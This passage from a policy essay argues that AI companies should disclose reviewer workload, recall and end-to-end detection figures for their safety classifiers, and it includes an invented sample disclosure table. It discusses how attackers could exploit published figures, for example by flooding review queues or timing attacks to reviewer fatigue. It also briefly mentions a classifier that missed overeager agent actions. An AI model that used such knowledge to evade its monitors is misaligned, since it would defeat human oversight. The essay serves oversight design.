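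Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people throughout this system for the Stanford Internet Observatory. They found police overwhelmed by the number of reports and often unable to tell which would lead to a child in danger. *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (gen-ai.news, 2026) notes that police and non-profits say it is getting harder to keep up, and presents OpenAI's classifier as a way to reduce the irrelevant material they must read.

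The economist Előd Takáts analysed the same incentive in banking, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Banks must report transactions that might be money laundering, and they face fines for failing to report a real case. Government investigators use the reports to choose whom to investigate. In Takáts's model, very high fines push banks to report transactions they barely suspect. The reports then contain less information, and if a bank reports every transaction, investigators can't use its reports to decide where to look.

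A simplified version shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is criminal, *k* the bank's cost of filing a report and *L* the fine for missing a real case. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

*p* > *k*/*L*

If a report costs $50 to file and the fine is $1 million, the bank should report anything with more than a one in 20,000 chance of being criminal. This calculation leaves out the investigators' time. If each report costs them $450 to check, charging the bank a $450 fee would raise its cost per report to $500 and its threshold to one in 2,000. Takáts proposed both lower fines and reporting fees.

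A fee on child abuse reports would be a poor remedy. ROOST says that thousands of registered providers under-report or don't report at all, and a fee would give them another reason not to. Weak reports can also become useful later, when a second report names the same person. Disclosure is milder than a fee and probably less powerful, but it would let NCMEC and the public see which companies send reports without checking them, as Amazon did for more than a year.

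OpenAI requires organisations to show that they can review and report flagged images before it gives them access to its new classifier. This keeps the first review with the organisation that raises the flags, but doesn't establish that the organisation has enough reviewers.

The third premise is weaker when a company pays its own reviewers, because extra flags raise its wage bill. But the company may save money by leaving flags unread, which harms people outside the company. And when users approve an agent's commands, the company doesn't pay them for their time.

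Even companies that accept all three premises have a reason not to publish first. ROOST recalls that François and four co-authors called this a "tragedy of first movers" in an earlier article. Testing these classifiers is difficult and legally risky, and the first company to publish invites criticism while competitors with worse products stay silent. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear liability. A common default would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, because every company would have to publish its weak results.

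### Objections

The most serious objection to disclosure is that attackers could use the figures, and for some figures this is right. If a company announces that its reviewers read only 12% of flags, an attacker learns that being flagged will usually do them no harm. Spare capacity is sensitive too. A team of 43 reviewers on Filter B can handle 5,160 cases a day and receives 5,085, so an attacker who knows this could make the queue grow with only about 75 extra flags a day. Detection rates by hour would show when reviewers are most tired.

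Companies can avoid much of this risk by delaying and rounding the figures they publish. A company can release a quarter's results six months later, when its staffing may have changed, and give load as a band such as "100 to 120 cases a day". Attackers then learn little they can use, while readers can still tell a team with three minutes per case from one with 30 seconds.

Companies have also published more dangerous numbers than reviewer workload figures. Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, and OpenAI's card shows which children its classifier is most likely to miss. Both companies decided that users and researchers needed to know. Reviewer workload figures help an attacker less than either disclosure, unless they reveal that many flags go unread. The public also has the most reason to know in that case, so a delay of a few months is easier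 to justify than permanent secrecy.

The figures aren't comparable across companies. A flag may refer to a message, a session or an account, and one company may count a passage as harmful that another treats as dark fiction. The three early users of OpenAI's classifier couldn't agree on which measure to report. Classifiers also differ in how they work. Some learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, according to the earlier article in Tech Policy Press. The combination can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden, so two tools with similar average scores may fail on images of different children.

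Companies can reduce this problem by stating the unit and the definition of harm beside each number. They should give raw counts as well as rates, so that readers can convert between units. Definitions will still differ, so ranking AI companies would be misleading for years. Readers could still compare a company's report with its previous one, without companies having to agree on definitions, and see whether its reviewers have less time per case than a year earlier.

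Companies will game the targets. A company can make its reviewer load look lower by merging 20 flags into one "case", counting supervisors as reviewers, or automatically closing the lowest-scoring flags. It can lower its wrongful-block rate by adding millions of trivial requests to the denominator. Safety teams could do this without intending to deceive anyone, just because managers reward the number that goes into the report.

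A report can partly guard against misleading figures by pairing each measure with another that would get worse if the company cut corners. If a company merges flags carelessly, reviewers will miss more seeded cases. If it closes flags automatically, end-to-end detection will fall. MASAI reported cancers found and false positives alongside workload, which is why its 44% reduction in workload is convincing. Pairing works less well if the company also writes the seeded cases, since it can make them easy. An outside auditor should supply some of them, or at least check a sample.

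**Pressure to cut false positives will lower recall.** The many users who are wrongly blocked complain, while the few people harmed by a missed case may never know that a filter was involved. Publishing the blocking rate could strengthen the complaints and push companies to raise their blocking thresholds. That would be a mistake in biology, where one missed case could matter more than millions of refusals.

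The objection is a reason not to publish blocking rates by themselves. If a report also gives recall, measured at the same threshold and in the same month, readers can see what a company gave up to please its users. Companies also already face this pressure. After complaints about blocked biology queries, Anthropic relaxed its filter and said only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Recall figures from before and after the change would be better evidence than that statement.

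Regulators should also avoid setting a maximum number of flags per reviewer or a minimum precision. A company looking for bioweapons work may sensibly pay for thousands of reviews that find nothing in order to catch one real case. Its safety report should show whether it has paid for enough reviews to do this.

### A sample disclosure

The table shows what the company with Filter B might report for one quarter. The company has 50 reviewers on duty each day, who work six hours and judge 150 seeded cases among the real ones. All the figures are invented.

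| Entry | Result | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flag | A person decides, and nothing is blocked before then | Public |
| Unit | One exchange, about 10 million a day | Public |
| Filter's recall | 85%, ±3.5 points (400 known harmful exchanges) | Public |
| Flags | 5,085 a day, about one in 60 correct | Public |
| Reviewer load | 105 cases per person per day, including seeds | Public, as a band |
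| Flags reviewed | 100% | Public after six months |
| Harmful seeds judged harmful | 80%, ±1 point | Public |
| Harmless seeds judged harmful | 1% | Public |
| End-to-end detection | 68%, ±3 points | Public |
| Harmless exchanges that led to a penalty | About 50 a day, or 5 per million | Public |
| Reports to outside bodies | 40, of which recipients could use 30 | Public |
| Spare reviewer capacity | 13% | Auditors |
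| Longest wait for a review | 42 minutes | Auditors |
| Harmful seeds detected, first and last hour of shift | 84% and 75% | Auditors |
| Threshold, review order and seeded cases | Full details | Auditors |

Readers can check the main result themselves, since 0.85 × 1 × 0.80 is 0.68. They can also work out that more than two in five penalties fall on harmless exchanges, because reviewers correctly uphold about 68 flags a day and wrongly uphold about 50. The company might prefer not to advertise this, but the report needs the raw counts because the 1% error rate alone makes the results look much better.

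The company should state next to the 85% recall figure that it is probably an overestimate, since it comes from cases that somebody had already found. It should also report recall separately for languages or groups of victims where it has enough cases, as OpenAI did.

The entries for auditors would help an attacker more than they would help the public. The review order shows which cases staff are likely to leave until last, and the seeded cases become useless once reviewers have read them. The fall in detection over a shift could also embarrass the company, so an auditor who finds a large fall should be free to say so publicly without saying at which hours it occurs.

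Confidential access of this kind already exists. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards and that OpenAI never released. It delivered its report four days before the model's launch and published its findings two weeks afterwards. The Digital Services Act has a similar arrangement for very large platforms' risk assessments and audits. A platform may leave out of the public version any details that would create serious security weaknesses, but it must send regulators the complete report and explain why it removed them.

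Some companies won't be able to fill in every row. OpenAI notes that US law forbids testing AI models with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material, which presumably rules out planting invented images in a review queue. A team that reviews such images could instead have a second person independently judge a sample of the flags, although this finds fewer missed cases. Small companies may lack the staff to run seeded tests at all, but they can still count flags, reviewers and hours. Software such as Coop already includes review queues and analytics.

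A row that a company can't fill should stay in the table, with an explanation of why it is empty. Coop similarly displays a model card for every outside classifier it connects to, even when the developer has supplied no information for it.
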